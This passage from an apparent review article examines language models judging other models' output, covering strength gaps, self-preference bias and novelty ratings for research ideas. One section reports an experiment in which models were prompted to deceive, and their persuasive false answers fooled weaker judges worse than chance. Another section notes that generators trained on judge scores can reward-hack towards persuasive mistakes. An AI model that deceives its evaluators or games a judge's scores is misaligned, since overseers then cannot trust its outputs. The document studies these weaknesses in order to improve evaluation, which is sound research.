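| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −30 | −12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −22 | −10 |

The average drop was 17.8 points. Fabricated facts caused the largest drop, at 33 points on average, and missing qualifications the smallest, at 9. On the full benchmark, GPT-4o had picked the right answer 80% of the time when the error was a fabricated fact. If it started from about the same level on these 200 items, a 38-point drop would leave it choosing the fabrication more often than the truth.

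GPT-4o also rated how subtle the planted errors were. It gave Claude's errors an average of 3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.82 for its own across the full benchmark. An evaluator who relied on these ratings would have concluded that the two sets were equally difficult.

Part of the 17.8-point drop may reflect the generator's style rather than its strength. In the original pairs, both answers usually came from the same model. In the new pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the flawed answer and GPT-4o had written most of the correct ones, so a judge that favored Claude's style could pick the flawed answer for that reason. Li and colleagues also compared only two generators and didn't measure the strength of either. Claude was much the better judge on the full benchmark (97% accuracy against 79%), but judging accuracy is only a proxy for strength as a generator.

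The judges ranked in nearly the same order on both sets, with rank correlations of at least 0.84 on every measure except missing qualifications, where their scores were too close together to rank reliably. A test built from one generator's errors may therefore work reasonably well for choosing the best judge of another generator's errors, but the judge's measured accuracy probably won't carry over.

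### Judges facing a model that tries to deceive them

The mistakes in these experiments were either accidental or planted on request. A generator that tries to persuade the judge is a harder case. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) prompted some copies of a model to answer honestly and others deceptively, so both kinds of answer came from a model of the same ability. They used generators with 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters, judges with 0.135 to 7 billion, and about 37,000 questions from mathematics, science, law and other subjects.

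When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judges' scores predicted which answers were honest less accurately than random guessing. A judge that understood nothing would match random guessing, so one that does worse probably understands enough of an answer to find it persuasive but too little to see that it is false.

Strength here means parameter count, and the judges came from different model families than the generators. A judge facing a model 5 to 20 times its size in this test could have had at most about 5 billion parameters. The experiment can't show whether a leading model of 2026 would fail in the same way against a somewhat stronger model, and its size ratio doesn't give a threshold for today's judges.

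The experiment is more relevant to systems that learn from a judge than to ordinary generators of research ideas, which aren't usually told to deceive. When a generator trains on a judge's scores, reward hacking can push it towards persuasive mistakes. Qiu and colleagues propose peer prediction instead, which scores an answer by how well it helps predict other models' answers.

### An early result from mathematics

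Researchers had noticed a related pattern earlier, when judges were much weaker. In *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), eight open models solved problems from three mathematics datasets and then judged pairs of solutions, deciding whether both, only one or neither was right. The judges recognised more than 95% of the cases in which both were right and had most trouble when both were wrong.

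In pairs with exactly one correct solution, the judge's accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the generally stronger model wrote that solution, but was often below 20% when the weaker model did. The difference in the two models' overall accuracy explained more than 78% of the variation in how well a judge did on these pairs.

Stephan and colleagues conclude that judges are biased towards better models, and suggest that these models write more convincingly. As evidence, they predicted 70% to 75% of the verdicts from simple features of the language, such as sequences of parts of speech.

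Selection could explain some of the pattern, though. Problems that a strong model gets wrong and a weak one gets right are unusual. Such a problem may mislead both the strong model and the judge, or the weak model may have reached the right answer by luck. One of the datasets was multiple-choice, so a solution could reach the correct option through bad reasoning, and a judge that read the reasoning could reasonably reject it.

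The result also illustrates the earlier point that a judge can rank generators correctly and still be unhelpful about individual answers. Suppose there are 40 pairs of solutions with one correct solution in each, and the stronger model wrote 30 of the correct ones and the weaker model 10. A judge with 95% accuracy on the first group and 20% on the second would give the stronger model about 91% of the wins, although it wrote only 75% of the correct solutions. This judge ranks the models correctly but exaggerates the difference between them, and it picks the correct solution only 76% of the time, compared with 75% for always choosing the stronger model. In practice, the researchers' judges likewise identified the better model reliably but couldn't reliably improve accuracy by choosing between its answers and another model's.

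### When judges reject sound work

There is less evidence that judges reject sound ideas they can't follow. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, judges accepted fewer correct answers as problems got harder, but they didn't penalise strong models for being hard to follow.

On a benchmark, every generator answers the same questions, but a generator of research ideas can choose its own problem. If a stronger generator chooses harder problems, a judge may reject more of its sound ideas because the problems are hard, even though the judge would accept the same generator's work on an easier topic.

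Judges can also reject sound work from every generator. The figures published by Pombal and colleagues allow a rough estimate of their programming judges' acceptance rates, meaning the share of tests that a judge says the program passes.

| Judge | Tests its own programs passed | TA | FA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 97% | 3% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 83% | 54% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49% | 93% | 66% |
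| Gemma 3 4B | 48% | 30% | 11% |

Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 4B were almost equally good at programming, but as judges they erred in opposite directions. The 12 generators' programs passed 73% of the tests, but the pass rate would be about 86% by Llama 4 Scout's verdicts and about 25% by Gemma 3 4B's. A judge's weakness at a task therefore doesn't predict whether it will be too generous or too harsh. Qwen 3 235B was a much better programmer than either, yet it still rejected nearly half of the passing tests.

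In the same study, weaker judges appeared to undervalue strong generators on health advice. Judges checked chatbots' answers against human-written criteria. The researchers compared their scores with the majority verdict of five large models, then subtracted each judge's average generosity. On this measure, Gemma 3 4B underrated GPT-5 by 12.5 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 12B by 8.1. The other Gemma, Llama and Qwen judges all underrated it too, by 0.4 to 7.5 points.

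Uniform leniency could account for this whole effect without the judges misunderstanding GPT-5. As with the conference reviews, leniency gives more undeserved credit to weaker work. Gemma 3 12B's published figures imply that it accepted about 87% of the criteria that answers met and 39% of those they failed. Applying these two rates to every generator would shrink the 32-point difference between GPT-5 and the weakest generator, Llama 4 Scout, by roughly 17 points, compared with a measured shrinkage of 14. The calculation is rough because the benchmark weights its criteria.

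### Strong judges and weak generators

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) reports what happens when the judge is the stronger model. Five models answered the MT-Bench chat questions and scored one another's answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the average scores.

| Generator | Qwen 2.5 7B as judge | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
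|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |

The researchers define a judge's bias towards a generator as the difference between its score and the average score from all five judges. GPT-5.2 marked Qwen 2.5 7B down by 1.04 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked it down by 1.14. These were among the largest penalties in the study. The two judges marked each other down by much less (0.71 and 0.23 points).

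However, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated all the generators strictly on this benchmark. Averaged over the five generators, GPT-5.2's ratings were 0.66 points below the panel's, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's were 0.43 below. The extra penalty for Qwen 2.5 7B was therefore about 0.4 points from GPT-5.2 and 0.7 from Claude.

Even that extra penalty may not be an error, because the average of five judges isn't ground truth. Qwen 2.5 7B's scores for the five generators spanned only 0.15 points and Llama 3.3 70B's spanned 0.67, while the scores from each of the three stronger judges spanned about 2.6 to 2.7. If the average includes only those three judges, the penalties for Qwen 2.5 7B fall to 0.3 and 0.4 points. It's more likely that the two weaker judges couldn't tell good answers from mediocre ones and inflated the weak generator's average. Confirming this would require human ratings of the same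 answers.

Across the benchmark, stronger models weren't consistently stricter judges. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average score as a generator and was also the most lenient judge. But on MindEval, where the models act as a counsellor in simulated mental-health conversations, the three stronger models all gave lower average scores than the two weaker ones, and Gemini 3 Flash was one of the harshest judges.

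Zhu and colleagues conclude that a judge's strictness depends on the benchmark. An evaluator who has measured it on chat can't assume that the judge will be equally strict with research proposals.

### Does the gap matter, or only the generator?

Most of these experiments vary the generator's strength or the judge's. The gap itself matters only if the harm from a stronger generator depends on the judge. If a stronger generator increased every judge's errors equally, switching to a stronger judge would reduce errors but wouldn't remove the stronger generator's advantage.

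The swap to Claude's errors seems to support a role for the gap, since the weakest judges lost about 24 points and the strongest lost 10. But the pattern can reverse if we measure the relative increase in each judge's error rate. If we again assume that the judges started from their accuracy on the full benchmark, GPT-4o's error rate on fabricated facts would rise from 20% to 58%, nearly three times as high. Claude Sonnet 4.5's would rise by fewer points, from 3% to 25%, but would be about eight times as high.

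Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a better judge doesn't always compensate for a better generator. GPT-4o had no advantage over Qwen2.5-7B as a filter, even on answers from strong generators, where neither helped much. Both judges may have been too weak to recognise the errors in those answers, in which case a leading model of 2026 might do better. For now, the evidence that stronger generators are harder to judge is firmer than the evidence that the strength gap between judge and generator is what matters.

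### From checkable answers to research ideas

All of this evidence comes from mathematics, factual questions, code and chat. It transfers best to ratings of soundness, because a research plan can contain a definite flaw, as a program can, and spotting it depends on similar skills. SoundnessBench showed that judges catch glaring flaws in a plan more easily than subtle ones. If stronger generators make fewer glaring mistakes but just as many subtle ones, FA will rise for their proposals as it does for their mathematics.

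It is less certain how well these tests apply to feasibility. Whether a laboratory can recruit enough patients or grow a crystal depends on practical facts that may not appear in the proposal, so the generator's reasoning skill may not affect how easy the problem is to spot. The tests apply even less well to novelty, because an idea can be free of errors but already published. For novelty, s is the share of ideas that are actually new, and a false acceptance often means that the judge didn't know the earlier work.

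There is no agreed right answer about how important a piece of work is, so the formula can't separate a judge's errors from a difference in taste unless the evaluator first chooses whose opinion counts. The chat scores have the same limitation.

A direct test for soundness would need the comparison missing from RQ-Bench, with blinded expert labels for ideas that a weak and a strong generator wrote under the same instructions. Researchers could then calculate TA and FA for each generator-judge pair. By a standard power calculation, detecting a rise in FA from 0.2 to 0.5 would take about 40 flawed ideas from each generator, and detecting a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 would take about 300. Noise in the expert labels would increase both numbers.

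## Separating self-preference from differences in strength

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own or its model family's output higher than its quality warrants. Evaluators often use one model as both generator and judge, so they need to know whether the high scores it gives its own work are biased or correct. If a strong model gives its own proposals an average of 8 and a small model's proposals an average of 6, evaluators can't tell from the scores alone, because the strong model's proposals may well be two points better.

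In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models assembled sets of story elements and then scored all the sets from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points higher than the other models' sets, the largest gap of any judge. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets among the best, so the quality of those sets probably explains much of the gap.

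Self-preference is hard to separate from differences in strength because a strong generator's errors are hard for any judge to detect. When a strong model misses errors in its own text, another judge might have missed them too.

### Comparing a judge with other judges

*IdeaScientist* measures "excess self-preference" by comparing each judge with the rest of a panel. For judge j and a system g that generates ideas, let

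d(j, g) = (judge j's average score for g) − (the other judges' average score for g)

The excess is then

excess(j) = d(j, own family) − (average of d(j, g) over all systems)

Comparing with the other judges removes differences in quality, as far as those judges can recognise them. Subtracting the average removes judge j's general leniency or harshness. Here are four invented scores:

| | Ideas from judge A's family | Ideas from a rival |
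|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Average of the other judges | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Difference, d | +1.0 | +0.4 |

Judge A scores its own family's ideas 2 points above a rival's, but the other judges also prefer them, by 1.4 points. Compared with the other judges, judge A scores its own family 1.0 point higher and the rival 0.4 points higher, so it is lenient by 0.7 points on average. Subtracting this leniency gives an excess self-preference of 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 points. The estimate is pulled towards zero because the average includes judge A's own family. Against the rival alone, the excess would be 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 points. The measure therefore halves the effect with two systems, but reduces it by only a ninth with nine systems, one of them from the judge's family.

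The measure can also show self-preference in an accurate judge. Suppose judge A's family deserves an 8 and the rival a 4, and judge A gives those scores. If the other judges bunch their scores in the middle, at 6.5 and 5.5, the differences are +1.5 and −1.5, and judge A has an excess of 1.5 without any bias. Weak judges do bunch their scores, as they did in *CyclicJudge*. The measure also misses any preference that all the judges share, such as a liking for model-written prose.

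*IdeaScientist* used a panel of five judges and found negligible excess self-preference in Qwen3.6-27B, less than in Claude Opus 4.8. This mattered because Qwen3.6-27B was the study's main judge, powered the best open version of its idea-generating system, and scored that system's output during training, which risks reward hacking. Human annotators who compared proposals without knowing their source also preferred the trained system to nearly all its rivals, though its lead over the untrained version could be due to chance. All the systems in the human comparison used the same underlying model, so the results support the system's design but don't test whether the judge is neutral between model families.

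### Tests with known answers

With ground truth, researchers don't have to treat other judges as the standard. Pombal and colleagues divide a judge's false acceptance rate on its own output by its average rate on output from unrelated model families. They exclude models related to the judge from the comparison because the judge may favour them too. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table shows four judges from the paper's programming test, in which a false acceptance means the judge wrongly said a program would pass a test.

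| Judge | False acceptance, own programs | False acceptance, unrelated programs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

The ratio of 20 has a small effect on GPT-5's overall pass rate because its programs failed only 337 of 5,685 tests. Wrongly passing 128 of those failures raises the apparent pass rate by 2.3 percentage points. At the rate for unrelated programs, the increase would have been 0.1 points.

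GPT-5 was also the best at programming, so its few failures may have been harder to spot than other models'. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one capable generator at a time and counted only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to wrongly accept its own program as it was to accept Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12.3 times as likely as it was to accept Qwen 3 235B's. Each comparison used fewer than 250 tests, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the 95% confidence intervals are entirely above 3.

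Matching on strength can change the result. On health advice, with a majority vote of five models as a proxy for ground truth, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.54 to 1.38 when it was compared only with generators of similar quality. Qwen 3 235B's fell from 1.12 to 0.95, so its apparent self-preference disappeared. Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.90 to 1.13, so the unmatched comparison had hidden a preference.

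Even two programs that fail the same test can be unequally hard to judge, since one might crash at once while the other mishandles a rare case. Also, if GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote a program, it may misread the problem in the same way when it checks its work. That would produce a high ratio without any favouritism, and hiding the author's name wouldn't prevent it.

Some evidence suggests that recognition plays a part in self-preference. Nine open-weight judges guessed whether they had written each program. Their combined ratio was 1.88 for their own programs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. This correlation doesn't show that recognition caused the difference, because a program in a model's most typical style may also contain its most typical mistakes.

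The health scores show how to tell family preference from leniency towards weak work. After the researchers subtracted Gemma 3 4B's general generosity, it still overrated itself by 10.9 points out of 100 and the two larger models in its family by 8.5 and 5.8. It overrated the two Llama models by only 1.6 and 0.5, although they were the weakest generators and would have gained most from leniency. GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points. Leniency can't explain that either, because GPT-5 was the strongest generator and leniency would have narrowed its lead. But GPT-5 may have been right about some answers that the five reference models misjudged, so its strength could account for some of the apparent self-preference.

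Other judges showed no such favouritism. On health advice, both Llama models wrongly accepted a smaller share of their own failures than of other models'.

### More reasoning did not help

Longer reasoning might help a judge catch more of its own mistakes. Pombal and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two judges on a test of simple instructions, such as avoiding commas. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low effort, 1.48 at medium and 1.60 at high. GPT-5 had failed only 32 of the instructions itself, too few to reliably distinguish any of these ratios from 1.

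The evidence from Claude Sonnet 4.5 is clearer. Its ratio was 0.98 at the default setting and between 1.55 and 1.63 at the three effort levels, while its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%. The ratio may have risen because extra reasoning removed more of the judge's errors on other models' work than on its own, rather than because the judge inflated its own scores more.

The scoring format made more difference. Self-preference was considerably stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they scored answers alone or checked them against separate criteria. Contests between research ideas often use direct comparison, so self-preference may affect them more.

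### Self-preference in a questioning game

*RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured self-preference on research ideas. Each of six models received the research problem from a published machine-learning paper and tried to work out the paper's solution by asking up to 100 yes-or-no questions, which another model answered using the full text. Three judge models rated from 1 to 10 how much of the real solution the final guess had recovered. Each judge came from the same family as at least one of the six guessing models.

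| Judge | Own family's guesses, compared with the other two judges | Other models' guesses, compared with the other two judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +1.51 | +1.21 | +0.30 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.13 | −0.46 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.71 | −0.88 | +0.17 |

Without the adjustment for leniency, Gemma would seem strongly biased towards itself and the other two biased against themselves. With it, all three favoured their own family by similar, small amounts.

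The Qwen judge still ranked its own family last of the six players. This is compatible with self-preference, because a bonus of 0.17 points is too small to lift a much worse guess above the others. Averaged over a panel of three judges, the bonus shrinks to about 0.06 points. In one version of the game, GPT-5.4 averaged 7.41, Qwen 4.94 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 4.93, so self-preference could have decided the order of Qwen and DeepSeek but not which model came first.

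These judges were given the real solution, so their task was closer to marking against an answer key than to rating novelty. Judges can probably favour models from their own family more easily when they have no such key.

### Leaving out judges from the same family

A common check for self-preference is to remove every rating that a judge gave to its own family and see whether the results change. Gao and colleagues did this for an experiment in which some players received a list of possible approaches that included the right one. Removing the same-family judge changed the measured benefit of this hint by at most 0.08 points. But the benefit is the difference between two scores for the same player, so any constant bonus from a same-family judge would cancel out even if that judge were included. The check therefore shows that the finding about hints does not depend on same-family ratings, but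 it reveals little about the size of the self-preference.

Excluding a model from judging its own work can also introduce an error. Removing the Gemma judge from the panel that scores Gemma's guesses would lower their score by about 0.5 points, of which only 0.1 is self-preference. The rest comes from the judge's general leniency, which would still benefit the other players. An evaluator therefore has to adjust for leniency before comparing scores from different panels.

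In a broader test, *AGENTIDEABENCH* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used judges from the Qwen, Kimi and GLM families to rate short research hypotheses from more than 30 models in five disciplines. When generators searched the literature for themselves, the three best open-weight models were GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5-397B, one from each judge's family. Removing all same-family ratings left the results and rankings essentially unchanged, which suggests that self-preference did not produce this pattern.

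The scoring rule already limited how much one biased judge could raise a score, because Mo and colleagues dropped the highest of the three scores on each criterion and averaged the other two. Suppose a judge gives its own family's hypothesis an 8 when it would have given a 6 without bias, and the other judges give 6 and 5. The average of the lower two scores is 5.5 either way. The rule doesn't prevent inflation when the biased judge is usually harsh. If that judge raises its score from 4 to 5 while the others give 6 and 7, the result rises from 5 to 5.5. The exclusion test is good evidence that the benchmark's rankings don't depend on self-preference, but it doesn't show that each judge is unbiased.

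### Telling judges who wrote the work

Chae and colleagues chose story elements for their test because the models picked 20 sentences from a fixed list of 200 and wrote nothing themselves, so a judge couldn't recognise its own prose. Each model's choices did still follow a distinctive pattern. Self-preference was 0.003 points on the seven-point scale after controlling for how harshly each judge scored and the average quality of each model's sets, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

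Average self-preference can be near zero even if individual judges are biased, because their biases can cancel out. When Chae and colleagues let the effect differ between judges, it varied substantially, so some models may still favour their own choices while others mark their own down. They also cite a study in which Roytburg and colleagues attribute almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions.

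Next, the researchers told judges that a set was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of these labels were false. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, regardless of who had actually made the selection. Six of the ten judges gave higher scores to sets labeled as their own, and lower scores to sets labeled as another model's, than they had given without labels.

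The researchers repeated the labelling test with 90 research proposals, which a separate model had first rewritten in a uniform style. On ten-point scales, the "own" label raised the novelty score by 0.24 points, excitement by 0.21 and the overall score by 0.20, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. The drop in feasibility shows that the label did more than make judges generous. A model told that it wrote a proposal may see it as bolder and harder to carry out.

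The real author had no significant effect in either labelling test, but that is weak evidence against self-preference. The researchers paired each judge's own work with another model's work that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. If the judge had already inflated its own work in those scores, the pairing would have hidden it. The effect of the labels doesn't depend on the pairing, since the text was identical under both labels. This label effect matters most in systems where a model reviews a draft that the prompt describes as its own.

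### Checking two judges generator by generator

Two judges are enough for a simple version of *IdeaScientist*'s measure. For each generator, the evaluator subtracts the second judge's score from the first's, then checks whether the difference is largest for the first judge's own ideas. *InsightPro* has a suitable design because five models generated ideas in 38 research areas, and both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 judged them.

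For novelty against the literature, the Astra judge scored Astra's own single-agent idea cards 2.4 points out of 100 higher than the Opus 5.5 judge did. That difference alone isn't evidence of self-preference. If Astra also scored other models' ideas 2.4 points higher than Opus did, it would only be more lenient. If it scored them 0.4 points higher, it would be giving 2 extra points to its own ideas, and if it scored them lower than Opus did, it would be giving its own ideas more than 2.4 extra points.

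On five-point scales, the two judges' ratings of the same cards differed by 0.88 points for importance but only 0.11 for soundness. A general self-preference would not by itself make one gap so much larger than the other, so part of the difference probably comes from the standard each judge applies to importance. If self-preference added a constant amount to scores, it wouldn't affect comparisons between idea-generating systems that all run on Astra, since each would receive the same amount.

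RQ-Bench allows the full calculation because both of its judges were also generators. For each generator, the table shows its win rate under the Gemini judge minus its win rate under the DeepSeek judge, using the comparative verdicts on non-obviousness.

| Generator | Gemini judge minus DeepSeek judge, percentage points |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4 |
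| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0 |

The difference was largest for GPT-5.5, which belongs to neither judge's family. It was above average for Gemini and its relative Gemma, but it also tended to increase with the generator's overall win rate. The simplest explanation is that the Gemini judge separated strong generators from weak ones more sharply, or gave fewer ties. Comparing Gemini with only the two weakest generators would have suggested a self-preference of about 9 points, even though the difference for GPT-5.5 was larger.

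### Self-preference beside the other distortions

On ten-point scales, direct estimates of self-preference in judging research ideas are about 0.2 to 0.3 points, both for ideas from the judge's own model family and for ideas labeled as the judge's own. Having a model polish 40% of a paper's text raised scores by 0.25 points. A judge's general leniency is often several times larger. The Gemma judge in the questioning game scored other models' work 1.2 points higher than its fellow judges did, and Llama-3.3-70B overrated conference papers by 1.5 to 2.4 points.

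Even a small self-preference can do harm. A self-preference of 0.3 points can reverse the order of two close competitors, which uniform leniency can't do. A small effect on average scores can also hide a serious weakness in checking individual pieces of work. GPT-5's bias added only about two points to its programming score, but the model missed 38% of the failures in its own programs. A research system that relies on one model to find the flaws in its own plans could have the same weakness.

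Self-preference also can't explain why judges and experts disagreed so sharply in RQ-Bench's blinded comparison. The judges favoured questions from GPT-5.5, which is unrelated to either judge, so replacing the judges with other unrelated models might not have changed the result.

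## Why a novelty rating depends on what the judge already knows

A judge that can't search the literature can't always tell a new idea from one it hasn't encountered. Even judges from unrelated model families can make the same mistake if none of them has encountered the earlier work.

*Creativity in a Nutshell* (Boden, 2004) distinguishes psychological creativity from historical creativity. An idea is psychologically creative if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, even if others had it before. It is historically creative if, "so far as we know", nobody had it before. In one of Boden's examples, a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her idea is psychologically creative, even though Shakespeare wrote the line four centuries earlier.

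Boden's distinction is about the person who has the idea, but a rating also involves a judge with limited knowledge. An idea can be new to the judge, new to the literature, or surprising to specialists in the field, and one does not imply another. The first measurement of a compound's melting point is new to the literature but will rarely surprise a chemist. A forgotten result from 1970 can surprise everyone now working in a field even though it is already in the literature.

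### Two solved problems

The problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős show how easily people confuse these senses. Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems listed 685 of 1,105 as open at the end of October 2025. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that published solutions are scattered across many sources, so a problem listed as open may have been solved decades ago. They report earlier solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved.

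In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several problems on the list. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), one of them, number 397, had appeared on the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The literature therefore already contained a solution that the website lacked.

The proof of Problem 728, by contrast, appears to be new to the literature. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the problem as the first Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously and for which nobody has found an earlier solution. A forum participant with a good record of finding such solutions searched for one and found none. But *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the problem as minor and within reach of known methods, so the result was probably not very surprising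 to the field.

A proof checker can confirm that both proofs are correct, but it can't distinguish the new one from the old one.

### How a known result looks new

A judge's knowledge stops where its training data stop. It also has gaps before that date, and these are probably largest for work that few people have discussed. Suppose that m earlier papers contain an idea, and that the judge has a probability q of recognising the idea from any one of them, independently of the others. The probability that it recognises none of them is

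(1 − q)^m

If q is 0.3, the judge will mistake an idea that appears in one paper for a new one 70% of the time, but an idea that appears in ten papers only 3% of the time. A weak judge can therefore be reliable about textbook ideas and unreliable about obscure ones. A few test questions with famous precedents would overstate its reliability.

A strength gap could make this worse, because a strong generator may have learned from papers that a weaker judge has not retained. For example, if the generator proposes testing a crop-disease program under different lamps because an old agricultural journal described such a test, the judge may give the idea full marks for originality. This can happen without any deception, and the generator's output may contain no sign that the idea is old.

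### How a judge misses real novelty

A judge can also underrate an idea's novelty if it recognises the parts but overlooks what is new about their combination. A new idea can also look like an error. One of the three kinds of surprise Boden describes comes from an idea that seemed impossible until someone had it. In her essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), she adds that such ideas can be so shocking that even fellow scientists struggle to see their value. A model judge that relies on what usually turns out to be true could have the same difficulty.

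In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on submissions to ICLR 2026. They labelled a submission novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the paper was accepted with ratings in the top tenth of its area. The less novel submissions met the opposite conditions. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write ideas from only the name of a research area, and assumed these were less novel than the best human ones. All six judges had finished training before the submission deadline, so they couldn't have learned the reviewers' verdicts.

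The judges read one human-written idea at a time and decided whether it was novel enough for a leading conference. Their macro-F1 scores ranged from 60.7 to 80.5, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. GPT-5.1 scored 75.2, but its successors GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 scored 64.4 and 66.6.

To check the assumption about generated ideas, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs, each with one human and one generated idea, without knowing which was which, and spent about ten minutes on each pair. Claude Opus 4.6 had failed to prefer the human idea in 25 of them. The professor preferred the human idea in all 30 and found none of the generated ideas novel. This is one expert's opinion of pairs chosen for being difficult, so it doesn't give an error rate, but it shows that the strongest judge missed differences a specialist could see.

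### A testbed in which the truth is known

These tests still rely on experts to judge what is novel. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) used claims they could check exactly instead of expert opinion, then measured how unexpected the true claims were to other language models.

Their claims are about two public machine-learning benchmarks. Earlier researchers had run every experiment in both and put the results in a table. NAS-Bench-201 covers small neural networks whose basic unit has six connections, each carrying one of five operations. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 designs, and the table lists each design's accuracy on three image datasets. HPOBench covers 30,000 combinations of settings for another kind of network, with results from five training runs for each.

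A claim says that a change has a larger or smaller effect under a certain condition. For example, "Setting connection 2 to a 3×3 convolution helps less when connection 0 is missing." (A 3×3 convolution is an operation that combines each point in an image with its neighbours.) To check this claim, the researchers calculate

d = (average effect of the change where the condition holds) − (average effect where it doesn't)

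The change applies to 12,500 designs, and connection 0 is missing in 2,500 of them. The values of d on the three datasets are −1.93, −2.73 and −2.57 percentage points. Yang and Shi's rule requires a difference of at least 2 points in the stated direction on every dataset, so this claim counts as false because the first value is 0.07 points short. Of the 1,740 possible claims about NAS-Bench-201, 198 (11%) are true. For HPOBench, where the threshold is 0.5 points, 41 of 296 are true.

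A generator reads a description of the benchmark and proposes ten claims in one call. The main generators were Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Separately, a panel of models estimates the probability of every possible claim without seeing the results. For each combination of change and condition, each member splits 100% among a larger effect, a smaller effect and no consistent difference. The standard panel is Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, excluding the generator if it is one of them. Yang and Shi average the members' probabilities and calibrate the averages against the table, so that claims with a calibrated probability of 0.4 are true about 40% of the time.

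### Truth beyond what the panel expected

Yang and Shi's score for a set of claims is

R = sum of (T − π)

T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the panel's calibrated probability that the claim is true. The T values add up to the number of true claims, and the π values add up to the number the panel expected to be true. A positive R means that more claims were true than the panel expected.

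Suppose a generator proposes ten claims and eight are true. If a panel gives these claims an average probability of 0.40, the expected number of true claims is 4, so R = 8 − 4 = 4. If a better-informed panel gives them an average of 0.75, the expected number is 7.5, so R = 8 − 7.5 = 0.5, even though the claims and the table are the same.

Both panels can be well calibrated even if one knows more than the other, because calibration corrects overconfidence but doesn't add knowledge. A panel that knows little about the benchmark will give most claims probabilities close to the overall share of true claims, while one that knows more will give higher probabilities to the true claims and lower ones to the false claims.

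A generator that is wrong more often can also get a higher R. For example, ten claims with π = 0.1, two of them true, give R = 2 − 1 = 1, while ten claims with π = 0.85, nine of them true, give R = 9 − 8.5 = 0.5. R rose in this way for two of the generators when they used a system tuned to a judge's preferences. Yang and Shi therefore count a higher R as an improvement only if the share of true claims is at least 0.8 times the comparison group's.

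### What happened when the panel changed

The table shows R for two generators on NAS-Bench-201, averaged over 24 sets of claims each. AUC is the probability that a panel rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Panel | AUC | R, Claude Opus 5.5 | R, Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.67 | 5.15 | 3.74 |
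| Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | 0.90 | 1.50 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.91 | 1.03 | 0.57 |

R for Opus 5.5 fell from 5.15 under the weakest panel, Haiku 5.5, to 1.03 under GPT-6 Astra. About 8.6 of the 9.9 distinct claims in each Opus 5.5 set were true, so Haiku 5.5 must have predicted about 3.4 true claims per set and GPT-6 Astra about 7.6. Most of what looked surprising to Haiku 5.5 was not surprising to GPT-6 Astra.

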